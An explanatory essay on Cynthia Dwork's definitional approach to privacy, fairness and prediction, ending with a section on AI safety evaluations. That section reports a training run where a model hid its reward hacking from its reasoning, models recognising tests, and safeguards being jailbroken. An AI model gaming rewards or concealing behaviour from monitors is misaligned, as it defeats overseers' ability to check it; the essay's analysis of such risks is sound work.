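# Cynthia Dwork's definitional approach and what it offers AI safety and governance

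## Defining privacy before building the system

In the definitional approach, the designer of a computer system first states exactly what the system must guarantee, and against whom, and only then builds it and proves that it complies. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard University, has used this approach to define privacy, fairness and sound prediction. Most evidence in AI safety comes from experiments and most evidence in AI regulation comes from audits, so a method that ends in a proof is worth examining as a model for both. Dwork's own writing on AI concerns prediction, privacy, fairness and public trust, so applying her method to the alignment of AI agents (getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend) relies largely on analogy.

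Dwork came to privacy from cryptography, where she formalised what it means for an encrypted message to resist modification. In 1992 she also proposed requiring email senders to do some computation for each message to deter spam, an idea later used in blockchains. She received the 2026 Japan Prize for her work on privacy and fairness, above all for differential privacy, the definition that the US Census Bureau applied to the 2020 census.

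### Propose, break, propose again

In *Differential Privacy*, a book chapter on what data analysis can borrow from cryptography, Dwork (2014) sums up the early history of ciphers as "Propose. Break. Propose again." Someone published an encryption scheme, a cryptanalyst broke it, and the designer patched it or started again, with no guarantee that the new scheme was any better. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest began instead by defining what it would mean to break a scheme and what the attacker could know and compute. A designer could then prove, usually by assuming that some computation is hard, that no attacker with those powers would succeed. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do.

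In *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 conference paper that gave the idea its name, Dwork begins defining privacy by asking what would count as a failure of privacy, how powerful the adversary is, and what the adversary already knows from other sources, such as newspapers or medical studies. The adversary is the party assumed to be trying to break the privacy guarantee.

It helps to distinguish the harm people care about, such as an employer learning of an illness, from the break, which is the exact event a proof has to rule out. Choosing the break takes judgement. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, which Dwork wrote with colleagues, shows that one can start with a break so severe that nobody would dispute it, in which the adversary correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. A technique that allows this has failed on any reasonable view of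 privacy, even before anyone has agreed on what privacy is.

A definition also needs a measure of how strong the guarantee is, because a system that releases anything useful will usually leak a little. It also needs to cover composition, which is how guarantees add up or weaken when someone combines several systems or releases. This matters because most organisations that publish statistics publish more than one table.

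A system can be proven secure and still be vulnerable if the definition of security leaves out a real attack. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting messages, by submitting ciphertexts of his choosing and learning whether they were well formed. A definition that assumes the attacker only eavesdrops does not cover this attack. In Dwork's account, researchers respond by adopting a strictly stronger definition, then designing a new system and proving that it meets that definition. The process repeats, as in the old cycle, but each round now keeps everything the previous round achieved.

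Sometimes the goal is too strong for any system to meet. Proving this saves designers from further attempts, and the details of the proof may show which part of the goal they have to give up, as happened with privacy.

### Failures without a definition

Organisations that released data about people used to rely heavily on anonymisation, deleting names and other obvious identifiers and publishing the rest. This often failed. Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" insurance data, which still contained birth dates, sexes and zip codes, against the voter rolls. AOL published search logs with random strings in place of user names, and a *New York Times* reporter traced one search history to Thelma Arnold, a woman in Georgia. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork attributes these failures to inadequate privacy goals rather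 than faulty implementation. In *An Ad Omnia Approach to Defining and Achieving Private Data Analysis*, Dwork (2007) calls such goals syntactic, meaning that they concern the form of the data, such as which columns are missing, and come with too little argument that meeting them amounts to privacy.

Releasing only totals does not protect people's privacy. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork gives the example of a Mr. X known to be in a medical database. An analyst asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, but the difference between the answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait. The curator, the person or body that holds the data, might refuse suspicious pairs of questions, but a refusal can also reveal information. Checking every new question against all the earlier ones is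 also computationally infeasible.

Another repair is noise infusion, which means adding random changes to the data or the statistics before publication. A 2003 theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gives a lower bound on the noise needed to protect privacy. Suppose that each of n people has one secret bit, 0 or 1, and that the curator will say how many 1s there are in any group, with an error of at most E. The attacker asks about every possible group, then goes through every possible database and discards any with a count that differs from the published answer by more than E. The true database always passes this test, so at least one database remains.

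Any surviving candidate database must be close to the real one. Among the people whose real bit is 0, the true count of 1s is zero. The candidate's count and the true count are both within E of the published answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the candidate is wrong about at most 2E of these people. The same argument applies to the people whose real bit is 1, so the candidate has at most 4E mistakes in total. In a database of 10,000 people, an attacker can therefore recover at least 9,904 of the secret bits even if every answer is off by as much as 24.

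Nobody can ask about every group in a large database, since there are 2^n of them, but later versions of the attack need far fewer questions. Dwork reports that noise well below the square root of n fails against a number of random questions not much larger than n. To add noise sensibly, a curator therefore needs a definition of what the noise is meant to protect.

### Dalenius's goal and why no useful database can meet it

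In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. This definition of privacy is attractive because it covers every kind of disclosure and does not count against the database what people reveal about themselves elsewhere. It is also very close to semantic security, the standard that Goldwasser and Micali set for encryption five years later, under which seeing an encrypted message does not help anyone work out anything about the original.

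Dwork illustrates an early difficulty in defining privacy with the example of someone who wrongly believes that everyone has two left feet. A database corrects the belief, and this person now thinks something quite different about each individual in it. It would be odd to call that a violation of anybody's privacy, yet the person has plainly learned something about individuals from the data.

The decisive example concerns height. Suppose that people regard their exact height as sensitive, and that a database contains the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, the American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but with the average from the database, the adversary can calculate her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

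Dwork and the cryptographer Moni Naor turned the example into a theorem about useful databases in general. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, set out the full proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful database must tell its users something they could not have predicted. Call this string of answers w.
2. Someone who knows the data distils from w a shorter string r that looks completely random to anyone who has not seen w.
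3. The same person takes a secret y about some individual, combines it with r bit by bit (the "exclusive or" operation, which a second application of r undoes), and hands the result to the adversary.
4. Without the database, that result is as good as random noise. With the database, the adversary learns w, works out r and recovers y.

In the height example, the Lithuanian average corresponds to r, and "two inches shorter" is the scrambled secret. Adding noise to the answers does not make the goal achievable, because the adversary can use a tool called a fuzzy extractor to recover the same r from a slightly wrong copy of w.

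Encryption can meet such a standard because the intended reader holds a key and the eavesdropper does not. A database cannot meet it because, in Dwork and Naor's phrase, "the obstacle is usefulness itself." The analyst and the adversary may be the same person reading the same answers, so no key can separate them.

Dwork and Naor acknowledge that their theorem establishes only that some dangerous piece of outside information exists, and they call the adversary who holds it "arguably contrived". But the underlying situation is ordinary, even if real attackers seldom receive specially scrambled secrets. Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, imagine an official who reveals that a man gave twice the average donation to a charity. The charity publishes its total takings and number of donors, so anyone can work out how much he supposedly gave. A curator cannot know which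 remarks like this people have already made or will make in the future.

### A promise about taking part

Terry Gross's absence from the database could not protect her, so it makes little sense to hold the curator responsible for protecting her. The curator can, however, control how much difference a person's own record makes. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute promise that nobody will learn anything about you with a relative promise that any output will be almost as likely whether or not you take part.

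She worked out the definition with Frank McSherry, and it grew out of closely related joint work with McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and puts out an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. Because D and D′ can change places, one person's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover a woman, and would turn her down with probability 10% if her record were missing. Including her record can raise that probability to about 11% at most.

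The inequality omits the adversary's outside knowledge by design. The limit applies to the outputs themselves, so it also applies to anything anyone later does with them, whatever else they know or learn. It also does not depend on some computation being hard. Dwork and Roth (2013), in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, note that nearly all the methods in the book, unlike most encryption, hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power.

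Differential privacy rules out some familiar practices, such as publishing the full records of a small random sample. Each person in the dataset has only a low chance of exposure, but that chance would be zero if they were not in the dataset. Multiplying zero by a finite factor cannot give a positive probability, so the practice is not differentially private for any ε.

### Working through randomised response

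Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is "a definition, not an algorithm". Many procedures can satisfy it, some more accurate than others. One of the simplest, randomised response, is forty years older than the definition. Survey researchers devised it in the 1960s for questions that people may not want to answer honestly, such as whether they have cheated on their taxes.

Each respondent flips a fair coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and by symmetry the ratio for a reported "no" is also 3. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Because everyone knows who took the survey, this calculation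 compares two possible true answers from one person, a variant of the definition that Dwork also uses.

A respondent who reports "yes" can always attribute the answer to the coin. That one answer can at most triple the odds that they cheated. An observer who thought the chance was 1% should now think it is about 3%.

The researcher can still estimate the true share of "yes" answers. If that share is t, the expected share of reported "yes" answers is 1/4 + t/2. If 40% of the reports are "yes", the estimate of t is 2 × (40% − 25%) = 30%.

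The coin-flip method loses a lot of accuracy. With 10,000 respondents, the coin flips alone typically throw the estimated count off by about 87 people. If the respondents trust a curator with their real answers, the curator can publish a much more accurate count. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the curator only needs to add noise on the scale of 1/ε to the total, drawn from the Laplace distribution, a curve that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. At the same ε of ln 3, the typical error is about 1.3 people, however many took part. Both procedures satisfy the same definition at the same strength, but they differ greatly in usefulness and in whom the respondents have to trust.

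Each answer is well protected on its own, but the protection weakens as answers accumulate. Suppose the researcher asks the same person the question ten times, with fresh coins each time. Ten reports of "yes" have probability (3/4)^10 if the truth is "yes" and (1/4)^10 if it is "no". The ratio is 3^10, about 59,000, so ε has grown to about 11, and the observer who began at 1% would end up above 99.8%. This is the worst case, which is what ε measures. Someone whose true answer is "yes" would more typically report it seven or eight times out of ten, which still multiplies the odds by 81 or 729.

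Under differential privacy's composition rule, the total ε of successive releases is at most the sum of their individual ε values, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A curator can therefore fix a total in advance, usually called a privacy budget, and divide it among the releases. To answer ten counts within a total ε of ln 3, the curator makes the noise in each ten times larger than for a single count, which gives a typical error of about 13 people. ε also adds across the members of a group, so the data of a family of four can shift the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(4ε). Lipton and Regan point out that the factor is written as e^ε instead of the more obvious 1 + ε because the exponents add in this way.

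Two anonymised releases may each look harmless but identify people when combined, and anonymisation provides no way to calculate that risk beforehand. In a 2026 lecture, Dwork compared each published statistic to a small X-ray, which does little damage alone but adds to a dose that can be ruinous (Davidson College, *Privacy Pioneer Cynthia Dwork Delivers Bernard Lecture on Data Protection*, 2026).

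The mathematics does not determine how much privacy loss is acceptable. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question" and had in mind values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and sometimes ln 2 or ln 3. Dwork adds that the choice is harder because a person's privacy losses accumulate across many databases over a lifetime. This is a practical problem for the definition, since a curator can keep a privacy budget for one database but cannot control the others. Every budget also runs out eventually, and Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy whatever method the curator uses.

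### The harm that the definition leaves out

Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary's insurer knows she smokes and raises her premiums. The study has harmed her, though it may also have helped her if it persuades her to quit. Dwork uses this story to separate harm that comes from a study's findings from harm that comes from taking part in it. Differential privacy limits only the second kind. Mary's premiums rise whether or not her records were in the study, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without her. Dwork and Roth accept that the insurer knows more about her than before, but in their view nobody has leaked her information.

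Some critics consider this definition too narrow. *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* objects that companies can use privacy-preserving techniques and still build models that intrude on people's lives. For example, advertisements for baby products can reveal a pregnancy to someone looking over the user's shoulder. *Needs of the mind*, a philosophical paper, argues more broadly that the concept of privacy should now cover harm from prediction as well as disclosure.

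These objections seem right about what people want from privacy, and a company that advertises its differential privacy as though it answered them is misleading its customers. But the objections don't show that Dwork should have made the definition stronger. Enough noise to keep Mary's insurer from inferring her risk would also hide the link between smoking and cancer, which the study was meant to find. If Mary needs protection from her insurer, it has to come from rules about what insurers may do with such findings.

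## Defining fairness and sound prediction

A rule about what Mary's insurer may do with its findings would have to specify which customers count as alike. Dwork took up such questions around 2011. They are harder for the definitional approach than privacy was, because people disagree about what fairness requires, and because nobody can observe the true probability that someone will repay a loan or survive cancer and compare a model's prediction with it.

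### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report about a credit card company that used data on visitors to its website, such as their approximate income and where they shopped, to choose which cards to show them. This raised the concern that the company might illegally steer members of minorities towards worse offers. The definition of fairness has to hold without any trust in the company, so the company is treated as the adversary.

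A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A similarity metric d gives each pair of people a distance, from 0 for people who are alike for the decision at hand to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. With only two outcomes, D can be the difference between two probabilities. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of seeing the better card, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

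The probabilities matter because a fixed cutoff breaks the condition. Someone just above a pass mark hardly differs from someone just below it, yet one is certain to pass and the other certain to fail. A fair classifier has to raise people's chances gradually as their scores rise.

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including any that treats everyone identically. The company therefore assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the fair classifier with the lowest loss. The company can pursue its own interests within the limits that d sets.

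### Blindness and equal selection rates

The simpler approach of hiding group membership from the classifier can still produce unfair results, as Dwork and her co-authors show with an example about students. In a minority group, teachers steer the most able students towards mathematics and engineering, while in the majority they steer them towards finance. Suppose there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and a fifth of each group is very able. A recruiter who looks only for finance students can find all 180 of the very able majority students but none of the 20 in the minority. This rule looks accurate because it finds 90% of the very able students, but it is unfair to the minority and makes the recruiter miss good candidates.

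The "awareness" in the paper's title means knowing about such differences. A good metric puts the able mathematician from one group close to the able finance student from the other, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Deleting the group label often does little to hide membership, because other data, such as months of online activity, can reveal it.

Another idea is to require equal selection rates across groups, which bias audits in hiring also compare. The recruiter can meet this requirement too and still pick the wrong minority students, if the same share of each group studies finance. A firm can also interview many minority candidates while avoiding the strongest, or deliberately choose unqualified ones and later cite their failure as a reason to discriminate. An advertiser can show a product to equal shares of two groups but choose people who want it from one group and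 people who don't from the other.

Individual fairness can also fail to protect a minority when groups differ a lot under the metric. Dwork and colleagues describe a population that is 10% minority, in which a metric based on data such as credit scores splits people into two distant clusters. In a population of 1,000, the lower cluster would contain 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. Individual fairness allows a lender to treat the two clusters very differently. A hostile lender could send the lower cluster an advertisement designed to offend, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

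They propose requiring equal rates between the groups, keeping the similarity condition within each group, and departing from it as little as possible across groups. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork compared the result to Texas's policy of guaranteeing university places to the top students from each high school.

### Who decides who is similar

Individual fairness mathematically generalises differential privacy, with people in place of databases. In differential privacy, the distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ, and society only has to choose ε. But individual fairness needs a distance for every pair of people, and a college with 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs. It also needs a new set of distances for each kind of decision.

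The moral question is therefore which metric d to choose. The 2011 paper calls justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and suggests that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Dwork told staff at EPIC, a privacy organisation, that fairness is hard to define "because there is no source of ground truth". By 2016 she considered fairness a much harder problem than privacy, and doubted that "humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom."

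Her reply to the difficulty is "sunshine", by which she means that whoever uses a metric should publish it, and people should have the right to argue about it and influence how it changes. She expected the first attempts at a metric to be wrong.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher raises four objections to individual fairness. Similar treatment does not guarantee fairness. Similarity metrics learned from human judgements may contain human bias. The condition cannot define fairness, because someone must make moral judgements before it can apply. And for many decisions no suitable metric exists, because the relevant values do not fit on a common scale.

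Publishing the metric is the best way to deal with bias, because people can only contest a metric they can see. It also makes violations easier to demonstrate. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. With a published metric, one pair of people is enough evidence, provided someone can estimate how likely each person was to get each outcome.

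Publishing a metric helps less where values conflict, because open debate may never lead to agreement. But a college still has to choose which students to admit, and it already weighs grades against hardship when it does, usually without saying how. Writing down a metric requires the college to state how it makes that trade-off.

Publishing the metric does not answer the objection that similar treatment can be unfair. Fleisher imagines a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, because it treats everyone the same, yet students who would have succeeded have a legitimate complaint. Changing the metric d cannot help them, because the requirement to treat similar people similarly only limits differences in treatment. Dwork's framework relies on the college's wish for good students to rule out such a policy, which is weak protection if the college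 does not want them. Dwork accepts that similar treatment is "clearly not the entire story". Fleisher is right that the requirement does not define fairness. It is still useful for holding a decision-maker to a metric it has published, but a proof of compliance only shows that the system is fair according to that metric.

### Fair parts, unfair systems

Composition is also harder for fairness than for privacy. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) consider a jobs advertiser and a household goods advertiser competing for the only advertising slot on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified, and the jobs advertiser bids for each with probability 80%. The household goods advertiser bids for the first person with probability 60% and for the second with probability 10%, which is fair by its own metric because the two people differ in how likely they are to buy.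 The household goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, so the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when they compete, whatever rule settles the ties. They also cite Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's study of how advertising meant to be gender-neutral can reach people unevenly because some groups' attention is in high demand.

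A simple repair is to pick one advertiser at random and run only that advertiser's classifier. If a fair coin decides, each person in the example sees the job advertisement with probability 40%. This is fair, but the advertising space stays empty more often.

Fairness has no general rule like differential privacy's rule for adding up ε values, so testing each component separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair. Even components that look unfair alone can sometimes form a fair system.

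### What a probability means for one person

Nobody knows the probability of an event that can happen only once, as Dwork pointed out in a lecture described in Northeastern University's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*. This is a problem even for decisions that seem to have an obvious metric, such as lending, where two applicants would count as alike if they were equally likely to repay.

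*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines what such a probability could mean. A prediction that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years might mean that 70% of patients of that type survive. This works if the model uses only a few facts, such as the patient's age and the shape of the tumour. If it uses a whole genome, almost every patient is the only one of their type. Alternatively, the prediction might mean that Nature assigns the patient a 70% probability of surviving and then draws the outcome. But then no one can tell from the outcomes whether Nature ever used a probability other than 0 or 1.

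The paper therefore compares outcomes instead of probabilities. Take people at random from the population and record what really happened to each. Then make a second set of records in which the model's predictions decide the outcomes, so that someone with a predicted survival chance of 70% appears as a survivor with probability 0.7. A distinguisher is a test that looks at a person and an outcome, and either accepts or rejects. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen class,

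|Pr[A accepts a real record] − Pr[A accepts a modelled record]| ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest gap allowed between the two probabilities, and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. Only this gap matters, so accepting a record does not mean approving of it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random enough if no efficient test can tell it from a truly random one.

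Suppose that two schools of equal size graduate 80% and 20% of their students, and a model predicts a 50% chance of graduating for every student. A test that accepts every graduate accepts real and modelled records with the same probability, 0.50, so the model passes. A test that accepts only graduates of the first school accepts a real record with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and a modelled one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap is 0.15, so the model fails this test if ε is smaller than 0.15.

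A model that predicts 80% for the first school and 20% for the second passes both tests, but it may be wrong about every individual, for example if each student's circumstances determined the outcome in advance and every true probability was 0 or 1. Suppose half the students at the first school have a mentor, and all of those students graduate, compared with 60% of the rest. A test that checks whether a record belongs to a graduate of the first school with a mentor is positive for 25% of real records and 20% of modelled ones. This test reveals the error only if it is in the chosen class and ε is below 0.05. Because an error of 20 percentage points for a quarter of the students changes the test's result by only 5 points, protecting small groups requires a small ε.

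Passing every test would not make the predictions fair either. If the second school graduates few students because it has little money, an accurate model will predict 20% for its students. Outcome indistinguishability requires a model to match the world as it is, including its injustices, so it cannot replace the moral judgement in a similarity metric.

### How much the tester can see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the guarantee, which they illustrate with a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival:

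| Level | What the board can use |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files and outcomes, real or modelled |
| Sample access | The same files, with the program's prediction for each patient |
| Oracle access | The program itself, which the board can run on any patient it chooses |
| Code access | The program's full code |

The no-access version is closely equivalent to multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction in each of many groups to match the actual rate of the outcome. The sample-access version corresponds to multicalibration, a stricter condition that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced earlier. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance, about 70% have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap.

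Suppose a model predicts a 100% chance of graduating for half the students at the first school and 60% for the other half, when the real rate in each half is 80%. The average prediction is right, so a test given only each student's school and outcome cannot detect the error. A test that is also given the predictions can look for students who had a 100% prediction and did not graduate. The modelled records contain no such students, but a fifth of the real students with that prediction did not graduate.

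The method for building such a model resembles repeated auditing. It starts with any predictions and searches for a distinguisher that can tell outcomes generated from them apart from real outcomes. If it finds one, it uses it to adjust the predictions, then searches again. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer to Nature's probabilities by at least a fixed amount, even though nobody observes those probabilities, so the process must stop after on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

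When tests have no access or sample access to the model, its size grows in proportion to the size of the tests multiplied by 1/ε². The model can be far larger under oracle access, because each test may run the current model several times, and the next version has to contain a copy of the model for every run. If tests make q queries, the size can grow like q raised to a power of the order of 1/ε². With ε = 0.1, ten queries, and the unspecified constants set to one, the model is about 100 times the size of the tests under sample access and 10^100 times under oracle access. The bound for code access is doubly exponential.

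If certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, better engineering cannot remove all of this computation. A test with oracle access can use the model's answers to easier questions to check its answers to slightly harder ones, as a teacher might check a long multiplication by asking the pupil for the smaller products. Passing every test in the chain can therefore require the model to solve a very hard problem, even if each test takes little computation.

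One version of the proof assumes that counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another, takes time that rises steeply with the size of the clique. Support for this assumption has weakened. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that even finding cliques is this hard, but an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) describes a new hypothesis, studied by Szeider, that would restore a similar bound for finding cliques. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for a much smaller ε, that the refutation does not affect. That proof uses the milder assumption that some problems solvable with modest memory have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one.

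An auditor with oracle access, who can run a program on cases of their choice, can apply much stronger tests than one who sees only past predictions. Dwork and colleagues therefore conclude that where courts use risk scores, auditors should at the very least have oracle access. They also warn that someone could build an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would detect, because a model can pass every efficient test without being close to the truth.

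### Larger classes of tests

The guarantee is only as strong as the class of tests, so later work has tried to enlarge the class. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for predicting which members of a professional network will connect with each other. The algorithm makes predictions one after another and handles infinite families of tests without going through them individually. The tests can concern pairs of demographic groups or the number of contacts that two people share. The guarantee requires no fixed population and holds even if an adversary who has seen all the earlier predictions chooses the outcomes. Over T predictions the total error grows only like √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The paper does not settle which connections a platform should encourage.

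*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that a model can fool tests much larger than itself, whereas earlier arguments suggested that it had to be larger than the tests. For any yes-or-no function of random n-bit inputs, however complicated, some model of size s fools every test of size up to s^100, with a gap of at most 0.1. Dwork and Tankala call this model a supersimulator and note that the idea was already implicit in the code-access result. The size s depends on the function and may be as large as n raised to an astronomically large power, so the result shows that such models exist but doesn't give a practical way to build them. Still, an auditor with far more computing power than a model cannot count on exposing its errors.

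The original definition covers only yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) builds on Dwork's work to cover more complex outcomes, including the next word or word fragment in a text. In one example, the tests are weighted sums of features that a fixed language model extracts from the preceding text. For tests and features of unit size, the average gap after T words is at most 4/√T, or 0.04 after 10,000 words and 0.004 after a million. This holds for words from any source, even a hostile one. The paper guarantees only that these tests cannot distinguish the model's output from the real text, not that the model's probabilities are close to any true distribution. A false statement can pass as easily as a true one if the tests give both the same result.

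## Formal guarantees and experimental evidence in AI safety

Evaluations are experiments that measure how an AI system behaves on chosen tasks or under attempts to make it fail. Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The model could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The tester would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

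The calculation assumes independent trials, drawn from the same kind of case that the model will meet in use. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their cases deliberately. If one prompt in a billion makes a model drop its safeguards, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, but whoever finds it can use it every time and share it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of detailed testing. They also conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly too strong, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still pass the test 37% of the time. Their larger worry is that people may start to drive more aggressively around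 such cars, so the test miles would no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system, which may be wrong. An evaluation runs the system itself, with any faults its designers left out of the description.

### How companies argue that their models are safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. One of its eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, and in two of them it goes no further than "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify the stronger conclusion only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, could be such a reason,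 because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would distort several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, and METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had raised the problem when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report.

METR's researchers also reviewed the new argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with its conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That doubt matters more than the agreement, since a finding of low risk means little if the same methods would have produced it even if the risk were higher. The review was fairly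 light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

Part of the trouble is that nobody has defined what the tests should establish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

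Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a measurement improved while the behaviour behind it got worse. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but traits of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those traits track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

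Talk of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake resembles anonymisation, which changes the form of the data but leaves the secret recoverable.

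### How to reuse a test set

Dwork has made one direct contribution to the theory of testing. Analysts commonly set aside part of their data, called a holdout, to check what they found in the rest. The first check is sound, but if they then adjust the analysis in response to the result and check again, they gradually fit the analysis to chance features of the holdout.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how using a holdout set to choose variables can inflate a classifier's score on that set. They simulated 20,000 records, half for training and half for the holdout. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict the label more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept each variable that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard deviation. A random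 variable passes this filter with probability 2 × 0.159², or about 5%, so around 500 pass by chance. A classifier that let 500 such variables vote scored over 63% on the holdout, but would have scored 50% on new data.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. When the analyst asks how well a rule performs, the algorithm compares the rule's results on the training and holdout halves of the data. If the results roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and counts the query against a limited budget.

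The noise that protects privacy also prevents overfitting here, because an analyst who sees only differentially private answers cannot tailor a rule to quirks in individual records. In the simulation, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. When the researchers gave 20 of the variables a slight real connection with the label, the analyst could still find a useful classifier. Up to constants, the number of rules that a holdout of n records can check is exponential in n, provided that no more than about n² of them overfit.

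The paper is about statistical analysis in general, so applying it to AI benchmarks is an inference. A developer who tries many versions of a model on one benchmark and keeps the best is in much the same position as the analyst. If a hundred versions all guess independently at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically score about 54%. An organisation could limit this inflation by keeping its questions secret and releasing scores through something like Thresholdout. These measures would not stop a model from recognising the test, and the scores would still apply only to the kind of question in the benchmark.

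### A guarantee for a language model

Dwork's definition already applies to some language models. Google released VaultGemma (Google, 2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, Google's procedure limits how much any one piece of text can change the parameters, then adds enough noise to obscure that change. Composition gives the total privacy loss over all the steps.

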